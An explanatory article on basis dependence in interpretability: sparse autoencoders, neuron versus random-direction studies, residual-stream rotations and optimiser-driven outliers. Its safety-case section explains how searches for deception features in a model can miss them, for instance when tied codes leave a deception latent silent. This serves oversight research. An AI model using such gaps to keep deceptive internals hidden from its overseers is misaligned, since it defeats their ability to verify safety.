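# Basis dependence in interpretability claims and what it means for AI safety cases

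## Bases, features and safety cases

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how neural networks produce their outputs by examining the numbers inside them. They usually assign meanings to units, such as a neuron that responds to curves, a direction that represents French, or an entry in a learned list of directions that represents deception. An interpretability claim is basis-dependent if researchers would have reached a different conclusion by describing the same network in different units. Many claims are basis-dependent to some degree. This matters because AI developers now cite findings about a model's internals when they argue that the model is safe. One tempting finding to cite is that a search found no sign of deception or some other danger.

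### Activations and bases

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, turns each piece of text into a vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the transformer computes at a given layer for a given position in the text. Every layer reads from and adds to one running vector, called the residual stream, and much interpretability work uses activations from that stream.

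An activation with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space, and the entries are its coordinates along d reference directions. A set of directions forms a basis when there is exactly one way to write each activation as a sum of multiples of those directions. The standard basis has one direction for each entry, but a network need not represent one concept per entry.

A network whose activations have only two entries could store the concept "French" along (1,1)/√2 and the concept "legal text" along (1,−1)/√2, which are perpendicular unit vectors. If a French contract has French at strength 3 and legal text at strength 1, its activation is (4,2)/√2, or about (2.83, 1.41). The first entry increases with both concepts, while the second increases with French and decreases with legal text, so each entry mixes the two. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts one axis along each concept, and the same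 activation then has coordinates 3 for French and 1 for legal text.

Whether the original axes were special depends on what the network does with the activations next. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe a thought experiment in which an invertible linear transformation is applied to the activations and its inverse to the weights that follow. The result is an identical model with different coordinates. Where this works, the basis is not privileged, and what coordinate 17 means depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. The residual stream largely lacks a privileged basis because of its architecture.

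An activation function that acts on each entry separately breaks the symmetry. ReLU, a common example, replaces negative numbers with zero. If French has strength 1 and legal text strength 2, the activation is (3,−1)/√2, and ReLU changes its second entry to zero. Applied along the turned axes, where the entries are 1 and 2, ReLU would change nothing. A layer with such a function has a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for its directions. They add that a privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether single neurons have meanings, but the features may still lie along other directions.

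### Linear representation and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions, so that an activation is a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ its strength. The features may be complicated functions of the input, but the activation must be a linear function of their strengths. Elhage and colleagues find this plausible because most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a later layer can pick out a direction in one step.

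The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version (all features are directions) and a weak one (some are). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples to the strong version, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric shells. The weak version is hard to refute, since a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question.

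Their survey also describes an experiment with linear probes (linear classifiers that read a labelled property off the activations) on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes trained to classify the stone on a square as black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes trained to classify it as the current player's or the opponent's reached 99 per cent. A search for "white" would therefore have found only a weak signal, even though the model tracked the board almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation should name the model, the location, the feature and the dataset, and should distinguish whether a linear readout can recover the feature from whether the model uses it to produce its output.

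A model can give perpendicular directions to only as many features as its activations have dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent many more features than this by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, in which one active feature makes others appear faintly active. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect of sparsity in toy networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When features were sparse, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions.

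In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many dimensions a model needs to store m features when at most k are active together. If any decoding method is allowed, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. If a linear readout has to recover every feature, the model needs at least the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and k² log m are enough. Since these numbers depend on m only through its logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions for a fixed k.

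The same work shows that the phrase "the direction of a feature" is ambiguous. Suppose the network writes "cat" along (1,0) and "happy" along (1,1)/√2. A probe that recovers cat without interference from happy must be perpendicular to happy, so it points along (1,−1), which is 45 degrees from the direction in which the network writes cat. Either vector could be called "the cat direction", and the two point the same way only when the features are perpendicular.

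### Sparse autoencoders

Under superposition no basis can list all the features, because a basis of d-dimensional space has exactly d members. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a longer list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time a production model of the AI company Anthropic. Their SAE takes an activation x and computes a value for each of its units:

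fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

This is the encoder. The vector wᵢ and the number bᵢ are learned, and the values f₁, f₂, … make up the sparse code, most of whose entries are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from learned directions dᵢ and a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

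The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is larger when the SAE copies its input less accurately. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE trades for sparsity. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty, and its encoder keeps only the k largest values. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) takes this variant as its starting point.

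The list of directions is called the dictionary, and each unit is called a latent. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that many researchers prefer "latent" to "feature" here because "feature" already has several meanings. The SAE learns these latents, and they may or may not match features of the model. People or another language model then name each latent by looking at the texts on which it fires and proposing a description.

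The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a piece of text. The reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions is not strictly a basis, because the "exactly one way" in the definition fails. Three directions in the plane are enough to see it. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. They sum to zero, so adding any multiple of the sum changes nothing:

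d₁ = d₁ + t(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) = (1+t)d₁ + t d₂ + t d₃ for every t ≥ 0

A single activation has infinitely many exact, nonnegative codes. The sparsity penalty is proportional to 1 + 3t, so it is smallest at t = 0, which gives the sensible code, with only d₁ active.

Sparsity cannot always single out one decomposition of an activation. For example, a dictionary in three dimensions could contain the four directions (1,0,1)/√2, (0,1,1)/√2, (−1,0,1)/√2 and (0,−1,1)/√2. The activation (0,0,√2) is the sum of the first and third, and also of the second and fourth. These two codes have no latent in common, yet each has two active latents and the same sparsity penalty. If the first latent is labelled "deception" and the encoder selects the second and fourth, the deception latent stays at zero. The user does not see the alternative, because a trained encoder returns only one code for each activation.

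A long-known condition rules out such ties. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that can be combined, with nonzero weights, to give zero. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) restates the result that a code with m active entries is unique if the spark exceeds 2m. The pyramid has spark 4 and m = 2, so it narrowly fails this condition. Nelson and colleagues proved a broader result. For some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder, there is another encoder that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. Even a perfectly stable dictionary therefore does not guarantee stable codes.

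### Three problems that are easy to confuse

A change of coordinates can leave the model's function unchanged. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude that if two settings of a network's weights compute the same function but differ in some internal quantity, that quantity is a property of the parameterization, not of the function. For example, attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between positions, ordinarily compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector through their dot product. Doubling every query and halving every key changes the vectors' lengths but leaves the dot products the same. Transforming the description along with the coordinates solves this problem. When the activations rotate, the SAE's dictionary and encoder can rotate with them, and Yao and colleagues show that every latent then fires exactly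 as before. A more general stretching of the space also preserves the latents' activations if the SAE is transformed to match, but it changes the reconstruction loss, so retraining the SAE might produce a different dictionary.

An activation can have more than one decomposition even in a fixed coordinate system, as the pyramid example shows with its two codes for one activation. Learned dictionaries add more freedom because their directions can vary between training runs, and a larger dictionary may replace one latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting). Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, would yield nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. This standard is deliberately modest, since two runs could agree and both miss the concepts that the model uses. But if they disagree,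 at least one has missed them.

The remaining problem concerns behaviour and can arise without any dictionary. Suppose a later part of the two-dimensional network depends on activations only through their dot product with (1,1)/√2. Researchers often add vectors, called steering vectors, to activations to change a model's behaviour. Here, adding (√2,0), (0,√2) or (1,1)/√2 raises the dot product by exactly 1. An experimenter who tries any one of these will see the expected effect and may believe that the vector is the model's own direction for the concept. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) uses the same geometry in a proof, where activations that differ only at right angles to a linear readout produce the same output from it. A real model has many readouts, so different vectors should have identical effects less often than in this example. Still, a test that scores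 a single behaviour can detect only differences in the readouts that affect that behaviour.

### Safety cases and the absence claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the practice's formal entry into the British nuclear industry to 1965 and says it has since spread to fields such as healthcare and car-making. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Buhl, Hilton and colleagues divide a safety case into a precise claim, the evidence, and the argument that links the two. They concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct one for the most advanced AI systems.

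Interpretability promised a distinctive kind of evidence. Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers might one day enumerate all the features of a model and so be able to show that certain mechanisms do not exist in it. They saw the difficulty at once and put it in a footnote: a model that represents the world well will represent deception too, so "there is no deception feature" is the wrong thing to hope for. A better claim would be that the deception features play no part in certain computations. Templeton and colleagues bore out the worry when they found latents for lying, power-seeking and bioweapons in an ordinary commercial model, and they warned that knowing about lies differs from telling them. The absence claim therefore has two forms, one in which the search finds no matching feature and one in which the feature exists but stays silent. Anthropic's 2024 sketch of an interpretability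 safety case is a worked attempt to build on evidence of this kind. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. If the model had the dangerous property, some internal feature would carry it, in a form that the search can recognise.
2. The search would find that feature.
3. The feature would fire on the occasions that matter.
4. The search found no such feature, or found it and it did not fire.
5. Therefore the model lacks the dangerous property.

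Only premise 4 is an observation. Premises 1 to 3 determine the sensitivity of the search, which is the probability that it detects the property when the property is there.

Feakins and colleagues object to AI safety cases that treat a system as safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and that the absence of crashes in test flights is only one part of the argument. This is a fair objection to a case that rests entirely on negative results, but such results still have value. AISI expects safety cases to include some, such as the failure of a well-motivated team of attackers to break a safeguard. That failure is informative to the extent that the attackers would have broken a weak safeguard. Similarly, a feature's failure to activate is informative to the extent that the feature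 would have activated if what it is meant to detect had been present.

That backing is uneven for premise 1. The circular representation of the days of the week shows that a model can use a concept that no single direction captures, and the Othello probes show how much a probe's success depends on defining the concept the way the model represents it. Premise 2 is hard to support because dictionaries are neither unique nor complete. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text mostly lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have one, so a concept can be missing from a dictionary because of the choice of training data.

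Premise 3 can fail when codes tie, as in the pyramid example, or when other directions have the same effect on behaviour as the monitored one. It is also hard to test. Templeton and colleagues could check with some confidence that a concept was present in the text when its latent fired strongly. They had more difficulty measuring how reliably the latent fired when the concept was present, which is the rate the absence claim depends on.

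## Single neurons compared with random directions

Early attempts to explain image networks treated the neuron as the unit of meaning. A researcher would choose a neuron, collect the images that activated it most strongly and look for something they had in common. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the unit had to be a neuron. If φ(x) is a layer's activation vector for image x, the top images for neuron i are those with the largest φ(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The same search can be run with a random vector v in place of eᵢ.

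Szegedy and colleagues searched held-out images for those that most strongly activated single neurons and random directions, first in a network trained on handwritten digits and then in AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. In both searches, the top images for a given neuron or direction looked alike. One neuron's top digits shared a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction's top digits shared a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer. However, they judged the images by eye and reported no count of how often either kind of direction failed to give a pattern.

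Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, supplied a count. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. Each unit of a convolutional network produces a map of activations over the image. For unit k they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all locations, and called the region above the threshold Mₖ. They then compared Mₖ with the region L_c that concept c occupies, adding up pixels over the whole collection:

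IoU = |Mₖ ∩ L_c| / |Mₖ ∪ L_c|

A unit counted as a detector for c if this ratio, the intersection over union, was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient. If a unit highlights 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 1,000 and they share 100, the ratio is 100/1,900, or about 0.053. The unit passes even though 90% of the pixels it highlights fall outside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

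They applied the test to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, then rotated the layer's activations at random and counted again. The rotated layer had detectors for 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. Yet the rotation destroyed no information, because the rest of the network can undo it and give exactly the original output. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks in a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, and found a drop in both. They also retrained the upper layers from scratch, reaching 51.7 per cent accuracy on rotated activations and 51.9 per cent on unrotated ones.

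The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different things. Top images show only what activates a direction most strongly, whereas the overlap score also penalises a unit for every instance of the concept that it misses. Zhou and colleagues give an example from the rotated layer, where the best direction for heads had top images that looked highly consistent but a lower overlap score over the whole collection. The tests also differ in what counts as a pattern. A person looking at ten pictures can accept any resemblance and name it afterwards, while a detector in the 2017 test has to match a concept on a list made beforehand. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found their experience consistent with both results, since random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than neurons did.

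### Why ReLU favours the neuron basis

The obvious source of the asymmetry that Bau and colleagues measured is the activation function, since ReLU gives a layer a privileged basis. Take x = (1,−1) on its way into ReLU, and let R be an anticlockwise rotation by 45 degrees, which sends (a,b) to ((a−b)/√2, (a+b)/√2). The order of the two operations matters:

ReLU(Rx) = ReLU(√2, 0) = (√2, 0)

R·ReLU(x) = R(1, 0) = (1/√2, 1/√2)

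The first result has length √2 and the second has length 1, so no later rotation can turn one into the other. The only rotations and reflections that give the same output whether applied before or after ReLU, for every input, are those that just reorder the entries.

If a neuron represents only one feature, ReLU can cut that feature off at zero without disturbing the others. This can encourage features to line up with neurons during training, though the algebra doesn't require it. Bau and colleagues found that the alignment varied with the training method. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales each unit's activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. They guessed that the rescaling makes it easier for a network's internal axes to rotate during training.

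### Neurons with several meanings

A privileged basis can still be a poor guide to meaning. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes units in the upper layers of an image network that seem to respond to a mix of different things. When the researchers searched for the image that would most activate one such unit, they kept getting a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. This is usually called polysemanticity, and superposition would explain it. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives polysemanticity as one of the main reasons the field came to prefer directions to neurons.

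A neuron can also appear to have a single meaning only because the researcher looked at too narrow a set of texts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early Google language model. Among questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meanings of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

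Pairs of annotators looked for a pattern in the top ten sentences for each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and in 29 sets of ten randomly chosen sentences. Both annotators found a pattern for 80 per cent of the neurons, 82 per cent of the random directions and 14 per cent of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together, and so similar, whatever the direction encodes. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, as some found nearly three times as many patterns per direction as others. But some patterns were real. Within a single collection, the frequency of a given word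 rose or fell steadily along a given neuron in 23 to 30 per cent of word–neuron pairs. In 1.9 per cent of pairs this happened in all four collections, far more often than expected by chance.

This experiment is weaker evidence about neurons than its wording suggests. What it calls neurons are coordinates of BERT's final activation for the marker that opens the input, not direct outputs of an elementwise activation function. Elhage and colleagues would not have called them neurons. An optimiser can give such coordinates some privilege, but it is unsurprising that they differed little from random directions. The lesson about data applies more widely. It is also a reason to distrust top examples as evidence in the 2013 experiment, because the ten images that score highest along a direction can be similar even if the direction has no meaning of its own.

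### Neurons in current language models

By the mid-2020s most researchers had moved from neurons to learned dictionaries. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers gave up on neurons too soon, partly because they had compared dictionaries with the wrong vectors. Each transformer layer contains an MLP, a small network that expands the activation into a wider hidden vector, applies an elementwise nonlinearity and projects the result back into the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the projection, where no elementwise function distinguishes the axes from other directions. Arora and colleagues used the hidden values before the projection, which are neurons in the strict sense.

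Their test was to find a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for a behaviour. The main task was subject–verb agreement: after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The measure m is the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. To test a circuit C, they replaced every unit outside it with its average value and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

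where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every unit averaged. If the gap is 5 in the whole model, 1 with everything averaged and 4.6 with the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. A companion measure, completeness, averages the circuit instead and leaves the rest alone. It should be near 0, because a rest that still performs the task would mean that the circuit had missed something.

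In Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The remaining gap closed when Arora and colleagues changed how they ranked the units. The older method averages gradients over a path between two inputs. The newer one freezes the nonlinear parts of the model and needs only one gradient. It scores each unit by multiplying the change in its activation by the slope of m with respect to that activation. With this method, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in the sentence, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. In two Gemma 2 models, circuits were also much smaller in the hidden neurons than in the MLP outputs, and the hidden neurons performed similarly to SAEs.

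A case study used the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method selected 257 neurons. From these, the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

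These results support using neurons as a basis for tracing computations, at least on the handful of tasks tested, but not every neuron is monosemantic. In Llama, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs can mean different things. One of the neurons most important for agreement is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, found further mixing inside single neurons. They split a neuron into several interpretable channels by rotating its weights until its effects fell on a few words of the vocabulary. Removing one channel selectively stopped some inputs from activating the neuron, or stopped the neuron from promoting a particular concept.

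A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input through a sparse layer of latents. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 public transcoders for latents whose encoder and decoder directions were both close to those of a single neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. These latents produced 58 to 83 per cent of all latent activations in the late layers of the Gemma models they tested, but close to zero in early layers.

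They also compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. A whole transcoder scored about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Its neuron-like latents alone did equally well, while all the others together reached only about 0.05. Neurons matched transcoder latents on an automated test of interpretability when the examples came from their strongest activations, but did worse when the examples came from their full range of activations. A neuron can therefore seem to have a single meaning in its top examples and still be polysemantic across its full range.

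### What "no neuron detects X" can establish

The statement literally means only that no neuron in the layers examined matched X closely enough, on the data used, to pass the chosen threshold. If the search covered MLP neurons and used varied data, this is a finding about how the network arranges its computation. It does not follow that the network does not represent X. The rotation experiment is a counterexample to that inference, because most of the concepts that had detectors in AlexNet lost them while the network's outputs stayed exactly the same.

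No rotation is needed if the network already spreads X over several neurons. Suppose neuron A fires at strength 1 on red things and on Mondays, and neuron B fires at strength 1 on red things and on tennis. Neither is a good detector of red, but their sum reaches 2 only for red, provided that Mondays and tennis never occur together. Similarly, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer are active and none is dedicated to the colour. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) argues more generally that studying neurons one at a time ignores the way representations are distributed across them.

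A search through labels can miss a neuron that responds to X. For the agreement neuron that scored highest at the subject noun, the automatic description of one sign begins with the Portuguese word "podem", and that of the other with references to objects or concepts. Arora and colleagues read the top texts themselves and found that the neuron fires on plural subjects in English. Someone scanning the descriptions for grammatical number could easily miss it. Bau and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in Network Dissection, where a unit that matches a concept missing from their image collection will score badly.

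The value of the statement depends on how often a concept that the network represents has its own neuron. For narrow concepts the rate can be very low. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and trained probes on selected neurons to recognise texts containing them. The probes scored 0.988 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so the information was there. They then checked whether each selected unit fired on the phrase in the text that activated it most. Transcoder latents did so for 75.6 per cent of the phrases and neurons for close to none. The rate for neurons rose to 20.1 per cent in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons and uses only some of them for each input. For phrases like these in the other models, a search for a dedicated neuron has a sensitivity near zero, so it will almost always find nothing, whether or not the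 network can recognise the phrase.

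## Coordinates of the residual stream under rotation

MLP neurons form a special basis because a nonlinearity is applied to each one separately. No such function acts on the residual stream, so the architecture leaves its axes largely arbitrary. Rotating the stream changes the value of coordinate 17, so a claim that this coordinate carries refusal no longer holds, while a claim about a direction can still hold if the direction is rotated too.

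### Rotating a model without changing its outputs

Let x be the residual activation at one position, written as a column of d numbers. Let R be a d × d matrix with RᵀR = I. Such matrices include rotations and reflections, and they preserve lengths and angles. The goal is to construct a model whose residual activation is Rx wherever the original model's is x.

The embedding, which gives each token its starting vector e, now has to supply Re. A layer reads the stream by multiplying it by some matrix W_in. Replacing that matrix with W_in Rᵀ cancels the rotation:

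(W_in Rᵀ)(Rx) = W_in x

Queries, keys, values and hidden neurons therefore take the same values as before. If h is the layer's internal result, the original layer adds W_out h to the stream. Replacing W_out with R W_out keeps the sum rotated:

Rx + (R W_out)h = R(x + W_out h)

The same argument applies to each later layer and to the output matrix, whose Rᵀ cancels the final R. Every candidate for the next token therefore gets the same score as in the original model.

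Normalisation needs one more step. Before each read, models such as Llama and Qwen apply RMSNorm:

N(x) = γ ⊙ x / rms(x), where rms(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

Here γ is a learned list of gains, one per coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Rotation preserves length, so rms(Rx) equals rms(x), but the gains are tied to particular coordinates and do not rotate with x. We can fix this by writing the gains as a diagonal matrix D, replacing the reading matrix W_in with W_in D, and setting every gain to 1. This leaves the function unchanged, and the remaining normalisation treats all directions alike. After the rotation, the reading matrix is W_in D Rᵀ. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries. This subtraction is linear, so the matrices that write to the stream can absorb it.

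Sweeney (2026) points out in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that the compression methods SliceGPT and QuaRot absorb the RMSNorm gains to rotate models. A deployed model may therefore have different coordinates from the one researchers studied.

### What remains possible with the gains in place

If the gains stay as a separate list, far fewer rotations work. The rotated model would have to apply the matrix RDRᵀ, and a list of gains can do that only if RDRᵀ is diagonal. Suppose there are two coordinates with gains 2 and 1, and R rotates them by 45 degrees. Then RDRᵀ has 1.5 in both diagonal entries and 0.5 in the other two, so each output coordinate would have to include half of the other coordinate's value. A 90-degree rotation works because it swaps the axes and reverses one of them, which makes the new gains 1 and 2.

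If eᵢ is the unit vector along axis i, then RDRᵀ multiplies Reᵢ by γᵢ without turning it. A diagonal matrix whose entries all differ does this only to vectors along the axes. So if the γᵢ all differ and RDRᵀ is diagonal, R must send every axis to an axis, possibly reversed. The matrices that do this are called signed permutations, and there are 2ᵈ·d! of them.

Two coordinates in a real model can have equal gains within one layer, but all the normalisation layers act on the same stream, so the pair can mix freely only if their gains match in every layer. Sweeney checked five public models and found no such pair. In LayerNorm models, subtracting the mean also rules out flipping signs separately, leaving only reorderings and a flip of all signs at once. Tests matched the algebra, with permitted relabellings changing the outputs of seven models by at most 0.00013 and individual sign flips changing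 those of GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, by more than 100.

This restriction comes from how engineers store the model. Once they absorb the gains into the weights, any rotation of the residual stream can be made without changing the model's function. Even without that step, reordering the coordinates is enough to undermine a claim about coordinate 17.

### Why trained models have special coordinates anyway

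Tim Dettmers had found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than any other. This would be unexpected if features pointed in arbitrary directions, because a large feature would then spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size on each. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates, where an even spread would put less than 3 per cent of a feature's size on each. They counted a value as an outlier if it was above 6 or below −6, and found outliers in 20 to 60 coordinates of a typical layer.

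They also used kurtosis, which needs no threshold. It is the average fourth power of the values' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their average squared distance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution and rises when a few values are extreme. If 1,279 coordinates follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and one coordinate has the value 20, the kurtosis is about 74. An activation made of features in random directions should have a kurtosis of about 3. The trained model's activations had a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the model's original axes were statistically special.

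LayerNorm does not appear to cause the extreme values, though it was an obvious candidate because it subtracts a mean across coordinates and gives each one its own gain. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that does neither. The new model performed just as well, and its extreme values were, if anything, more pronounced.

Rounding was another possible cause. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Rotating the trained model raised its loss on average, but by much less than the difference between two random seeds. To test whether rounding had an effect during training, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation for every layer, and the other used a separate rotation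 for each read and write. Both trained as well as the original and had a kurtosis of about 3 in the stream itself.

The model with a single rotation still had outliers, but only in the coordinates in which its layers computed. The outliers almost disappeared in the model with many rotations. They therefore seem to require many layers that share the same axes, and the model can work well without them.

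The remaining candidate was the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice for training language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the average gradient by the root of the average square. On the first step this leaves little more than the sign of each gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3,1), Adam's step is proportional to (1,1). If we rotate the gradient anticlockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.41, 2.83), but Adam's step is still proportional to (1,1). Rotating that step back to the original axes gives about (1.41, 0), which points in a different direction from the original step. Plain gradient descent (SGD) would move along (3,1) in either case. Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the cause only provisionally, because they had reached it by elimination and might have missed another cause.

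Later experiments compared the optimisers directly. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), GPT-2 models had a kurtosis of 140 when trained with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which also rescales each weight separately) and about 3 with SGD. In a model with only 12 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) exceeds 100 with Adam and stays near 0 with SGD, although SGD needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

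Normalisation layers also influence outliers. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, kept Adam but replaced the normalisation layers with other ways of stabilising training. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, this lowered their version of kurtosis by up to four orders of magnitude. But outliers still appeared with a normalisation layer that had no gains. Such a layer treats every direction alike, so it cannot determine which coordinates become large, but it probably helps large values grow once Adam has favoured some axes.

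The large values may also be useful. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that models use them to rescale the rest of the activation. If 100 coordinates all equal 1 and one rises to 20, RMSNorm shrinks the other 99 to about 0.45. According to the paper, removing the outliers without providing another way to rescale harms the model. This is compatible with the rotation experiments. A large value along any direction would lengthen the activation and shrink the rest, so the outliers' size can have a purpose even if their alignment with the axes is a side effect of training.

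High kurtosis shows that the axes differ statistically from other directions, but not what, if anything, a special coordinate represents. There may also be special directions unrelated to the axes. Guda describes the geometry of the stream relative to the output direction of the model's predicted token. That direction comes from the model's output matrix, so it rotates with the stream.

### Newer optimisers

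Muon is a recent alternative to Adam for weight matrices. It keeps a running sum of past gradients, M, and factors it as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is diagonal. The update is UVᵀ, which replaces each diagonal entry of Σ with 1 and doesn't depend on the coordinate axes. If the stream is rotated by R, then for a matrix that reads from the stream, M becomes MRᵀ and the update becomes UVᵀRᵀ, which is the old update rotated in the same way.

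Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that SGD, Muon and Shampoo have this property. Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor lack it, and Adam is unaffected only by reorderings and sign flips of the axes. In one experiment, Singh made two copies of a transformer that computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The copies stayed equivalent under SGD but separated at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores were 56 per cent apart. The experiment shows that Adam's updates depend on a choice of axes that has no effect on the loss, though it did not measure outliers in the residual stream.

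Muon should therefore remove the cause that Elhage and colleagues proposed. The best evidence comes from *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (2025), which trains models without outliers by combining Muon with a single-gain normalisation and an extra learned matrix after the embedding. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model trained with Adam. The paper credits Muon with eliminating privileged bases, but the project's code page, *Outlier Safe Pre Training* (2025), reports that excess kurtosis was still 361.35 with Muon alone and no Adam. Muon removed most of the effect in that comparison, but the other two changes were needed to remove the rest.

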